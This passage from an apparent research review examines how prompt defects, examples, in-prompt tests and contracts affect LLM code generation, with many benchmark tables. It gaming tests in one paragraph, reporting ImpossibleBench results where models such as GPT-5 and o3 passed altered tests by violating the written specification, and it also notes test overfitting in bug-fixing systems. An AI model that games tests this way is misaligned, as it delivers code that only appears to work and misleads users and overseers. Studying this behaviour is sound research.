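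None of the three tested whether a structured prompt is more resistant to an injected defect. Zi and colleagues deleted paragraphs and sentences, but had no equally informative prompt in another format for comparison. The students' missing clues are natural prompt defects, and they show how fragile a brief description can be. But without a rich version of the same prompts, we can't tell whether the loss would have been smaller.

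Pereira came closer to measuring robustness by comparing results across the ten wordings of each request, though none of the wordings was meant to be defective. For requests about performance, the standard deviation of Pass@1 fell from 1.6 points with the single line to 0.6 with detailed prose and 1.1 with JSON. For requests about clean structure, it rose from 0.8 to 1.3 with detailed prose and 1.0 with JSON. Neither format significantly reduced the variation in Pass@1 after Pereira corrected for multiple tests. Measures of code style did vary less, but that is to be expected, because the ten detailed versions shared much of their text and so differed less from one another than the ten single lines did.

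A direct test would be to write the same requirements once as continuous prose and once under headings, then delete the same requirement from both. If redundancy protects the model, performance should drop about equally in the two versions, because they repeat the same facts. A smaller drop with headings would be evidence that the layout itself helps, perhaps by making it easier for the model to find the remaining facts or detect that something is missing.

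## What do input-output examples contribute?

Examples help most when the expected outputs settle something the description leaves open. Strong models often infer the missing rule from a few examples, though stating it in words works better. When the description is already precise, examples may add little, but a wrong example can still do a lot of harm.

### Three things an example can do

Suppose someone asks for the second largest number in a list, leaves out the word "distinct", and adds the example that [9, 9, 4] gives 4. The example settles an ambiguous rule, because the answer shows that the two nines count once. It also shows the data format, with one list going in and one number coming out. Finally, it may be a retrieval cue, if the model has seen the same example beside a familiar solution. Liang and colleagues name much the same three routes by which an example can raise a score.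 Changing the expected output should affect each of them differently:

| What the example does | Without the output | With a false output of the same type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settles a rule | Benefit disappears | Model may adopt a wrong rule |
| Shows the format | Only the input format remains visible | Benefit remains |
| Prompts a familiar solution | Benefit remains if the input alone is familiar | Benefit may remain, unless the false output points elsewhere |

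### Correct, false and missing outputs

Liang and colleagues made these changes on 710 tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. They removed the examples from each description and tested it in four forms: alone, with correct examples, with the same inputs but wrong outputs, and with the inputs only. They kept the function's interface the same and excluded from scoring every input shown in any prompt. The five models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, none of which reasoned at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

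| Benchmark | Description only | Correct examples | Wrong outputs | Inputs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+, average of five models | 67.2 | 75.7 | 56.5 | 70.5 |
| MBPP+, Qwen3.8-27B | 70.9 | 79.5 | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| HumanEval+, average of five models | 83.9 | 85.2 | 68.3 | 83.4 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.8-27B | 89.6 | 94.3 | 64.3 | 91.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of five models | 37.4 | 36.9 | 32.1 | 37.0 |
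| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.8-27B | 53.1 | 54.1 | 43.4 | 52.6 |

On MBPP+, whose descriptions are often a single sentence, correct examples raised the average score by 8.5 points. Inputs alone account for 3.3 of those points, which must come from the input format or from recall. The outputs add the other 5.2, and the gain from them was larger than chance would explain for all five models. Some of that gain may still come from format, since an output also shows whether to return, for example, a list or a single number. But wrong outputs of the right type pushed the average well below the score for the description alone, so the models were evidently using the values as well.

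On HumanEval+, correct examples raised scores by about 1 point on average, while wrong ones lowered them by almost 16. The drop shows that models do use the examples, but correct ones add little because the problem descriptions usually state the rule already.

No model clearly gained from examples on LiveCodeBench. The measurements there are noisy, even though the models always took the most probable next token. In three runs that differed only in task order, the benefit of correct outputs over inputs alone was 5.1, 2.3 and −2.9 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Choosing tokens this way evidently doesn't guarantee the same program every time, so noise could also explain some of the broken and repaired tasks in the experiment by Akli and colleagues.

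### One description, two sets of outputs

The paired test by Liang and colleagues shows whether a model learns a missing rule from correct outputs, because its example outputs follow one of two rules that the description allows. Wrong outputs can't show this because they contradict the description. The test's 20 kinds of task include removing duplicates, choosing the first or last of several tied values, counting or skipping overlapping matches in a text, and merging intervals that only touch or leaving them separate. The two rules give different outputs on all three example inputs.

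Because the models usually favour one rule, their success depends on which rule the user wants. If users wanted each rule equally often, the published rates would give the following percentages of programs that follow the intended rule:

| Model | Description only | With three examples | With the rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40 | 48 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 60 | 94 |
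| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 80 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 | 83 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 38 | 49 | 56 |

For the two largest models, three examples close more than 60% of the gap between leaving the rule out and stating it. The surviving samples in the k-avoiding problem may have helped in the same way. For Qwen3.5-9B, examples close only about a quarter of the gap, although it can write nearly all the programs when the text states the rule. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B often fails even then, so its low score partly reflects weak programming.

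Models can also write a familiar solution when the examples contradict it. In one of the tasks on removing duplicates, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote `list(set(data))` for both sets of example outputs. This common Python shortcut guarantees neither the original order nor a sorted one. When the examples required the less usual rule, 65% of this model's programs still followed the usual one.

The averages depend heavily on the choice of rules. Qwen3.8-27B switched rules every time in nine of the 20 kinds of task and never in three. Because there are so few kinds of task, the 95% confidence interval for its switching rate is wide, from 47.5% to 83.1%.

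### Are better tests better examples?

Liang and colleagues tested whether the examples that catch the most bugs are also the most useful, using 180 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each task they chose two sets of three tests of similar length, one good at catching faulty programs and one poor at it. On a separate collection of faulty programs, the good sets caught 92.3% and the poor sets 62.0%.

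Including examples in the prompt helped, but how well they caught bugs seemed to matter little. Sets that were good at catching bugs raised scores by 3.9 to 6.7 points over the description alone. Depending on the model, scores with these sets were between 0.6 points lower and 1.1 points higher than with poor sets, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

A likely reason is that many tests catch mistakes the model wouldn't make. Of the 1,236 faulty programs in the separate collection, only four came from models. The rest were correct programs that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by changing a comparison. An example helps a model only if it corrects something the model would otherwise get wrong, which is often an unusual case. Midolo and colleagues found that when models improved a failed prompt by adding examples, the new examples often covered such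 cases.

### Tests placed in the prompt

The largest gains come from putting the scoring tests in the prompt. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) did this with five fairly small models on 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks combine many software libraries. They used the benchmark's short, conversational descriptions. In one condition, they also told the models not to use the tests to write their code. The table shows Pass@1 in percent.

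| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 41.2 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 29.7 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 39.5 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Seeing all the tests at least doubled every model's score, and forbidding the models to use them made almost no difference. But when the prompt contains every test, the score can't distinguish a program that does the task from one that merely fits the tests.

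The condition with half the tests is more informative, because programs also had to pass tests that the models weren't shown. It still produced 60% to 64% of the full gain, which suggests but doesn't prove that the models learned something general. A program might already have passed the hidden tests and failed only on a visible one, in which case fitting the visible half would be enough. Scoring the hidden tests separately would settle whether the models learned something general.

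Ben Sghaier and colleagues also read the programs for more than 30 tasks. Most often, the models used the tests to work out what the description meant. One task asks for data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, the models wrote programs that expect an ordinary file path, but the tests use addresses that begin with "file://". In another task, the tests require an exact error message, and models given the tests produced it. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the tests supplying requirements that the short descriptions leave out, and in this sense the baseline prompts were defective.

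Following the tests closely sometimes led a model to write incorrect code. One task requires the program to raise an error if a dictionary is missing from the data. OpenCoder-8B got this right when given half the tests. The full set includes a case with an empty dictionary, and after seeing it the model wrote code that substitutes an empty dictionary for a missing one, so the program never raises the error. Such losses were much rarer than gains. Out of 854 individual tests, each model newly passed between 213 and 230 with the full set and newly failed between 32 and 49.

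Ben Sghaier and colleagues saw no overfitting to weak tests, but BigCodeBench's tests are unusually thorough. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), however, calls overfitting a clear problem in current systems that fix reported bugs. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden tests of function or security, depending on the method. One of these programs checked URLs correctly in every visible test but failed on several unusual kinds of URL.

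### Why do some studies find no benefit?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, got nearly the opposite result on HumanEval. Adding one to ten examples from the unit tests lowered Pass@1 for all five models, and so did removing all the examples. Four of the five did better with no examples than with extra ones.

| Model | Original prompt | Examples added | All examples removed |
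| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek (6.7B) | 68.0% | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.6% | 50.4% | 54.9% |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 22.0% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| CodeGen (7B) | 21.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| InCoder (7B) | 7.9% | 4.5% | 7.2% |

Part of the apparent harm from added examples is an artefact of the averaging. The "added" column includes one prompt for each spare unit test, so a problem with ten spare tests counts five times as much as a problem with two. The other columns count every problem once.

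The different mix of problems affects the published averages. Wang and colleagues report the average size of the change from each added-example prompt, ignoring whether the score rose or fell. For InCoder that is 1.97 points, yet its average score fell by 3.34. On the same mix of problems, an average fall can't be larger than the average change, so at least 1.37 points of InCoder's fall must come from the different mix. The same comparison shows a smaller discrepancy for CodeLlama and CodeGen. It shows none for DeepSeek or Llama 3.1, but the mix could have affected their averages without producing a visible discrepancy. The ranking of "none" above "more" is therefore weak evidence for any of the models.

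Differences in the task and the models probably explain most of the remaining disagreement with Ben Sghaier and colleagues. Both teams drew their examples from the tests used for scoring. HumanEval's docstrings usually state the rule and already include examples, so adding more mainly lengthens the prompt, whereas BigCodeBench's short requests leave out details that only the tests supply. Wang and colleagues also used older and smaller models, and small models made poor use of outputs in the paired test.

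The column for removed examples doesn't have the averaging problem. It shows DeepSeek losing 11.7 points, whereas DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost nothing on HumanEval+ when Liang and colleagues removed the examples. Wang and colleagues sampled programs with more randomness, and the prompts differed in other ways, but neither study isolates the cause of the different results.

*StoryCoder*, which mainly tests whether retelling problems as stories helps, reports a much larger effect of removing examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash had ten attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. Without examples, its score with ordinary prompts fell from 96.2% to 93.3% on HumanEval, from 53.1% to 38.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 60.0% to 35.1% on problems from the contest site Codeforces. The average loss was 14.2 points with ordinary prompts and 5.1 points with stories. The stories may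 have preserved some of the information in the examples, if the model could see the examples while writing the stories.

The LiveCodeBench result is hard to reconcile with the one from Liang and colleagues, because both studies used 175 problems from the same release and the same two contest sites. Scoring doesn't explain the difference, since Liang and colleagues also report scores on the complete official tests, and those show no clear benefit from examples either. The difference may come from the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, so it could work through a sample and detect a misreading of the task. Liang and colleagues switched off this kind of reasoning in the models that have it.

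The data format is another possible explanation. A HumanEval prompt includes a function signature, whereas a Codeforces program has to read its input as raw text. A model that misjudges the layout of that text will probably fail in all ten attempts. The losses are smallest on HumanEval and largest on Codeforces, which fits this explanation. It also fits a simpler one, that examples matter more when a problem is hard and its statement is short. The Codeforces problems were all difficult, with statements of at most 1,000 characters. Testing the model with inputs alone would help separate these explanations.

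### When an example contradicts the prose

A wrong example is a prompt defect. It can arise easily, for instance when someone changes a rule in the text and forgets to update the example. For *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) created this defect by hand in all 164 HumanEval problems. In one, the instruction is to increase every number in a list by 1, but the examples show increases of 2.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) fell from 65.6% to 53.3%, and DeepSeek Coder from 71.8% to 61.6%. The models could ask a question instead of writing code, but ChatGPT did so for only 6% of these prompts and DeepSeek Coder for 15%. DeepSeek Coder's score is probably too high, because a manual check found that the second model, which answered the questions, often gave DeepSeek Coder the missing information when it hadn't asked a question. This almost never happened with ChatGPT.

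Wrong examples did far more damage when the description was also vague. ChatGPT solved 33.8% of the problems when only the description was ambiguous and 20.4% when the examples were wrong too. In the list problem, the version with both defects says to increase each number by "a number", and both examples add 2. The prompt is now consistent, so a model that adds 2 follows it correctly but fails the tests, which still expect 1. The prose and the examples can thus each compensate for defects in the other.

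Wrong example outputs can hurt a newer model more than an older one. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, they lowered Qwen3.8-27B's HumanEval+ score by 25.3 points compared with having no examples, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's by 12.7. The two models that gained most from correct outputs in the paired test also lost most from wrong ones. Both results could come from greater use of the example outputs, though Liang and colleagues caution that they haven't shown a causal link.

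Telling a model which source to trust can help when tests conflict with the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems so that a program could pass them only by violating the written specification. The models saw the tests and could resubmit after a failure, which puts more pressure on them than an example in a docstring does. In one version, the tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 passed 92% of these problems with loosely worded instructions, but only 1% with a stricter prompt that told it to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The stricter prompt also lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. In another version, which falsified a single output per problem, GPT-5 passed 2.9% with the stricter prompt. Scores on the unaltered problems did not differ significantly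 between the two prompts.

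## Do explicit contracts in the prompt help?

When a model writes a contract from the task and then writes code from both, its accuracy rises by a few percentage points at most. Contracts that people supply can help more, because they can contain requirements the task description leaves out. But stating input conditions can make programs slightly worse on ordinary inputs. No published study appears to have tested whether a contract makes a prompt defect less harmful.

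A contract can serve as guidance in the prompt or as a check on the finished program. For example, the prompt for second_largest might include the postcondition that exactly one distinct value is greater than the result. If the contract is only guidance, the model may or may not follow it, and a program that violates it isn't rejected. If the contract is also used as a check, separate software compares the program with it and rejects the program if it doesn't comply.

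### How a model writes its own contract

Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, introduced CG2, a method that uses contracts purely as guidance. It works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned version of a model reads the task and writes a contract in JSON. The contract describes the program's interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Each condition appears twice, as a machine-readable expression and as a description in English.
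2. The same fine-tuned model compares the contract with the task. It looks for wrong, vague or missing conditions, and for expressions that don't match their descriptions. If it finds a defect, it makes up to five attempts at a repair. A repaired contract replaces the original only if it passes a new review.
3. The original model, without the fine-tuning, receives the task and the contract together and writes the program. Its instructions give the task priority if the two disagree.

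No step uses test results or a reference solution. For the fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini wrote contracts for 3,714 other problems, and the researchers kept 2,165 of them after a simple test of the resulting programs and a manual review.

### What the contracts added

The test set was 1,007 programming-contest problems from the TACO collection. Each model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

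| Model | No contract | Untuned contract | Fine-tuned contract | Validated and repaired | Total gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 | 3.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 | 1.5 |

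Contracts from the untuned models added only 0.10 to 0.99 points, or one to ten problems. The full method added 1.49 to 3.27 points. Every step helped every model, but the best result was only 21%.

To judge how firm these gains are, one needs to know how many problems changed in each direction. Gidey and colleagues report this for the validation step:

| Model | Gained | Lost | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
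| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 32 | 20 | 13% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27 | 21 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 25 | 14 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6 | 2 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 16 | 42% |

The last column assumes that validation was as likely to break a program as to fix one. Under that assumption, chance could plausibly explain any single model's gain. Together, the five models gained 112 problems and lost 73. If their results were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 200. The results aren't fully independent, because all five models attempted the same problems, but validation probably helps slightly.

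There are no such counts for the method as a whole. For Qwen3.5-27B, validation alone changed the outcome of 38 problems. If the whole method changed twice as many, a net gain of 15 would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The gain of 33 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite would be much harder to explain by chance.

The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model restates the task in ordinary prose before writing code, so we can't tell whether the contract format helped or whether the model benefited from going over the requirements first.

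### A contract that was half right

In one TACO problem, the program has to calculate a quantity for every run of consecutive elements in a sequence and combine the results. The untuned DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite described this correctly in English in its contract, but the accompanying formal expression calculated the quantity only once.

For example, suppose the quantity is the number of distinct values and the sequence is [4, 7]. Summing it over the subsegments [4], [7] and [4, 7] gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while calculating it once for the whole sequence gives 2.

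The program repeated the mistake in the formal expression and failed, although the task and the English description were both right. Redundancy didn't protect the model from the faulty contract. The same model solved the problem when given a contract from the fine-tuned version, in which the description and the expression agreed.

However, the model had also failed this problem without a contract, so the faulty expression didn't spoil a program that would otherwise have worked.

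### Do correct contracts lead to correct programs?

Two of the researchers compared each final contract with its task. The table combines their four kinds of defect and leaves out a few contracts that were too incomplete to judge.

| Model | Correct contracts | Solved with a correct contract | Solved with a defective contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 176 | 36% | 14% |
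| Ministral-3-14B | 362 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 201 | 32% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 395 | 25% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 426 | 31% | 14% |

Even after validation and repair, fewer than half of each model's 1,007 contracts were correct. Models were more than twice as likely to solve a problem when the contract was correct, but this doesn't show that the contract was the reason. Gidey and colleagues point out that an easy problem is easier both to specify and to program.

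Their figures suggest that problem difficulty explains much of the gap. A missing condition should mislead a model less than a wrong one, because the prompt still contains the full task. Yet across the five models, 15% of the programs passed when the contract's main defect was a wrong condition, and 14% when it was a missing one. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite also had the fewest correct contracts but gained the most from the method, while Qwen3.5-27B had the most correct contracts and gained the least. A fairer comparison would show how often each model solved the same two groups of problems without any contract.

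Validation was poor at finding defects. The researchers reviewed all of Qwen3.5-27B's contracts before repair and judged that 481 needed repair. The validator flagged 296 of those, but it flagged 211 of the 526 that needed no repair. The validator's MCC was 0.21, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These counts also make it unclear whether the repairs helped. The researchers found 526 acceptable contracts before repair but only 426 correct ones afterwards, with another 20 too incomplete to judge. Either the repairs damaged more contracts than they fixed, or the two reviews applied different standards. If the repairs damaged more than they fixed, the six extra problems that Qwen3.5-27B solved after validation are hard to attribute to better contracts.

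Gidey and colleagues also gave this model one part of each contract at a time. It solved 198 problems without a contract, 204 with only the invariants, 208 with only the preconditions, 211 with only the postconditions and 213 with all three parts. These differences are too small to rank the parts, and the low result for invariants is weak evidence about invariants that people write, which Onagh and Nayebi found to be associated with fewer failures. The three separate gains add up to 29 problems, almost twice the gain of 15 from the complete contract. The parts may therefore repeat much of the same information, or almost any restatement of the task may help a little.

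### Contracts that someone else supplies

A model that derives a contract from the task can only spell out what is stated or implied in the task, or fill gaps with its own assumptions, whereas a person can add requirements. *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints* (Newcomb, 2025) tested six models on specifications for whole object-oriented classes. Adding explicit preconditions and postconditions improved the models' initial accuracy in Python, Java and C++, particularly in Python. Weaker models benefited most.

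This agrees with the direction of the CG2 results, but the improvement here may come from information the prose lacked rather than from the contract form.

*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) studied whether generated programs enforce the preconditions in their prompts. Its 364 tasks come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and their preconditions are written as assertions, lines of code that stop a program when a condition is false. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* had introduced such assertions to keep invalid inputs out of the tests, and suggested that they could also clarify a prompt.

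Lim and colleagues did the reverse and created inputs that violate the preconditions. If a task has n conditions, there are 2^n − 1 ways to choose which ones to break, so a task with three conditions has seven. For each choice, a logic solver searched for an input that breaks only those conditions. They kept an input only if the reference program could run on it with the assertions removed. A program had to reject these inputs with an error.

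The researchers used the original prompt, a version that also states the preconditions in prose, and a third version that adds a few invalid inputs with the error each should cause. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Ordinary tests: original | With preconditions | With invalid inputs too | Invalid inputs rejected: with preconditions | With invalid inputs too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
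| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 80.8 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 27.2 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.6 | 22.7 | 48.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.4 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76.0 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 74.8 | 70.6 | 69.7 | 24.3 | 51.8 |

The paper labels the ordinary scores Pass@1, but they may be the average share of tests passed. They don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, and they are higher than the shares of fully correct programs that the paper gives elsewhere.

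With the original prompts, the programs rejected none of the invalid inputs. The models may not have been at fault, because those prompts didn't ask for checks. Under design by contract, the caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, and even the prose version can be read that way. In one task, its wording is "the first input must be a non-empty string", which could be a promise about the input or an instruction to check it. When the prompts included the invalid examples, which remove this ambiguity, the programs rejected about half of the invalid inputs.

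The loss on ordinary inputs matters more for the question of guidance. Stating the preconditions lowered scores on ordinary tests by 4 to 8 points, although these tests never violate a precondition. One HumanEval task shows how a program can go wrong when the prompt also contains invalid inputs. The task is to sum a list after squaring the numbers at positions divisible by 3 and cubing those at other positions divisible by 4. The model added suitable checks, but its program left the number unchanged at any position divisible by both 3 and 4. Position 0 is one of these, so the program returns 5 instead of 25 for the list [5].

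Lim and colleagues suggest that writing the checks takes some of the model's capacity away from the main task. If so, having the model write the program first and add the checks afterwards should remove most of the loss. Doing this recovered an average of only 1.8 of the 6.5 points lost with the third prompt. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may also have contributed, by cutting off models that reason at length before writing code. That can't be the whole explanation either, since Gemma 3 doesn't reason this way and still lost 7 points when the prompt stated the preconditions.

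### How often is the contract itself wrong?

Models larger than those in the CG2 experiment write better contracts but still make many mistakes. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, had three models write contracts from HumanEval+ descriptions. They counted a contract as sound if its precondition admitted only valid inputs and its postcondition accepted the reference program's results. An automatic checker searched for a counterexample to each contract for up to one minute. On the first attempt, 81% of GPT-5's contracts were sound, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for CodeQwen 2.5.

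A sound contract may still be too weak to rule out wrong programs. For the task of finding the largest prime factor of n, a model wrote a postcondition requiring only that the result be prime and divide n. If n is 15, this accepts 3 as well as the right answer, 5. Richter and Wehrheim therefore also tested the contracts on faulty programs. At most 40% of GPT-5's contracts and 18% of CodeQwen 2.5's were both sound and strong enough to expose every faulty program for their task.

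In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write complete preconditions and postconditions for 40 new variations on HumanEval tasks. No model got all the tasks right, even though the descriptions included examples. The models did better on preconditions, which is unsurprising because most were simple, whereas 28 of the 40 tasks needed a postcondition with nested conditions, an explicit loop or recursion. Extra, automatically generated tests exposed wrong answers that had passed the handwritten tests.

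Those were small, self-contained functions. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses 420 functions from 121 real software projects and also finds a large gap between postconditions that are correct and those that are complete enough to detect defects. The gap is wider for complex functions and for those that depend on other parts of their project.

When a contract serves as guidance, a weak postcondition may do little harm because the prompt still includes the full task. A wrong postcondition is more serious because it contradicts the task, which introduces a new prompt defect.

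Checking a program against its contract makes it possible to reject faulty code, but it also makes the quality of the contract even more important. In *ATLAS* (2025), a model writes a contract first and then has to produce code that a verifier can prove correct. At that stage, the model may strengthen the contract's guarantees but can't remove any. With the sound contracts from Richter and Wehrheim's experiment, an automatic checker detected 69% to 74% of the faulty programs, depending on which model wrote the contracts. But a verifier checks only whether the program satisfies the contract, not whether the contract expresses what the user wanted. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The contract fixes the length of the result but doesn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists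 [1, 2] and [3] it accepts [9]. Of the programs that passed verification in the study, only 42.3% got through three further checks of the contract without a warning, although some warnings may come from failed proof attempts or faulty reference contracts.

### Would a contract protect against a prompt defect?

The CG2 and ContractEval experiments didn't inject defects into the task descriptions, and no published study appears to have tested the same defect with and without a contract. The result of such a test would probably depend on whether the contract was written before or after the defect entered the prompt.

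Suppose the word "distinct" is deleted from a request for the second largest distinct number. A contract written before the deletion still requires exactly one distinct value to be greater than the result, so the model can infer that the answer for [9, 9, 4] is 4.

A contract derived from the damaged request can't recover the missing word, so the model has to guess, just as it would when writing the program directly. It might write that the result is the second entry after sorting the list from largest to smallest, which gives 9. The prompt then contains a precise statement of the wrong rule. CG2's validation step would have no basis for rejecting this contract, because it compares the contract with the damaged task, which allows that reading.

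A derived contract could still help if the information is available elsewhere in the prompt. In the k-avoiding problem, for instance, the sample answers imply a rule. A model could write that rule as an explicit precondition, and would then be more likely to follow it. A user who reads the contract might also notice a wrong assumption before the model writes any code.

To test these possibilities, researchers could give models each defective prompt without a contract, with a contract written from the intact task, and with one derived from the defective text. If only the contract from the intact task helped, that would suggest the benefit comes from restoring the missing information. If the derived contract also helped, making the model spell out the requirements would be somewhat useful even without that information.

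## When do constraints and extra detail mislead the model?

Extra detail misleads a model most clearly when it contradicts the rest of the prompt or reads like a requirement that the user never intended. Models have also solved some problems only after the prompt lost a constraint or became vaguer. The researchers who found this think certain words and numbers had led the models to recall wrong solutions, but chance could explain many of these cases.

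### Problems solved only after the prompt got worse

Akli and colleagues looked for LiveCodeBench problems that at least two of their ten models solved only with the defective prompt and that no model solved only with the original. They found 47, of which 33 had vaguer vocabulary and 14 had one constraint removed. They take the agreement between models as a sign that something in the original prompts was misleading.

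Some agreement would arise by chance, however. Suppose a mutation repairs a share p_i of the 1,055 problems for model i. If the repairs fell on problems at random, independently for each model, the share of problems repaired for at least two models would be

1 − Π(1 − p_i) × (1 + Σ p_i / (1 − p_i)).

With the published counts, this comes to about 58 problems for vaguer vocabulary and 31 for a removed constraint. The actual numbers, before excluding problems on which another model got worse, were 69 and 27. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. But vaguer vocabulary repaired 15 problems for three or more models, compared with about six expected by chance, so some problems were more prone to repair than others.

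Those may simply be problems that the models could barely solve. If breaks had also occurred at random, about 64 of the 96 cases would have had none, but only 47 did. So repairs and breaks tended to affect the same problems, as one would expect if those problems were borderline.

Lenient tests are a less likely explanation. On average, the tests ran 91% of the lines and 83% of the branches in the repaired programs, about the same as for programs that passed only with the original prompt.

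### A wrong formula for the road network

One of the repaired problems is the road network described earlier, where the mutation deleted the limit on each road's length. The network is a tree, so there is exactly one route between any two cities. The task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city.

AtCoder, the contest site that published the problem, explains the solution by starting with a round trip. Such a trip has to use every road twice, so its length is twice the total length of the roads. A traveller who doesn't need to return saves the route from the last city back to the first. The largest possible saving is the longest route between any two cities, called the diameter, so

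shortest trip = 2 × total length − diameter.

If three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 meet in one city, their total length is 9 and the diameter is 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model's program subtracted the longest single road instead of the diameter, which gives 18 − 4 = 14. Without the limit on road lengths, the model wrote a correct program. It finds the diameter by searching for the city farthest from an arbitrary starting point, and then for the city farthest from that one.

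Akli and colleagues suggest that the limit of 10^9 and the words "Beware overflow" in a sample steered the model towards a shortcut that works for star-shaped networks. This explanation is weak, though deleting the limit may still have caused the change. The shortcut works only if the network has a single road, and it fails on the three roads above, which form a star. The overflow warning also seems to have stayed in the prompt, since the limit is the only deletion listed. And overflow concerns the size of numbers, which has no obvious connection with confusing a road with a route.

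The original prompt also contained a sample whose correct answer was 11. The faulty program gives 14, so the model had the information it needed to catch the mistake but didn't use it.

### A currency exchange in the wrong direction

The other detailed example involves vaguer vocabulary. Each of N countries has its own currency, and a person who holds some of each can exchange currency 1 for currency 2, currency 2 for currency 3, and so on, at fixed rates. The task is to end up with as much of the last currency as possible. AtCoder's official solution starts with country 1 and makes as many exchanges as possible at each step, so the proceeds can be used in the next.

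The order of the exchanges affects the result. Suppose someone has 4 units of currency 1, 1 unit of currency 2 and none of currency 3. Two units of currency 1 buy one of currency 2, and three units of currency 2 buy one of currency 3. Working forwards from currency 1, the person gets 2 more units of currency 2 and exchanges the resulting 3 for 1 unit of currency 3. Working backwards, the person can't make the second exchange with only 1 unit of currency 2, and the 2 units gained afterwards stay unused.

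With the original wording, the model's program worked backwards. The mutation changed "countries" to "entities", "currency" to "resource", "pay" to "give up" and "gain" to "acquire", and the model then wrote a program that worked forwards. Akli and colleagues say that people naturally think of currency conversions in reverse, and that the neutral word "resource" removed this association. They don't test this explanation, and the mutation changed several words at once. One could test it by replacing only "currency", sampling many programs from each version and counting how often they work backwards.

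### How the researchers explained the repairs

Akli and colleagues also classified two larger sets of repairs by hand. The first contains the 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a constraint was removed from the prompt.

| Supposed effect of the deleted constraint | Repairs |
| --- | --- |
| It led the model to read the input in the wrong format | 21 (39%) |
| It led the model to a wrong algorithm | 19 (35%) |
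| It led the model to a faulty optimisation | 9 (17%) |
| No identifiable effect | 4 (7%) |
| It matched a memorised but wrong template | 1 (2%) |

In the largest group, the algorithm was always correct. Some LiveCodeBench problems supply a list in brackets, such as [3, 1, 2], and a program that splits this text at the spaces crashes when it tries to turn "[3," into a number. Akli and colleagues think that a line such as "1 ≤ nums[i] ≤ 10^5" led the model to associate the problem with others that use a different input format. Even if they are right, the obvious remedy is to keep the constraint and state the input format more clearly.

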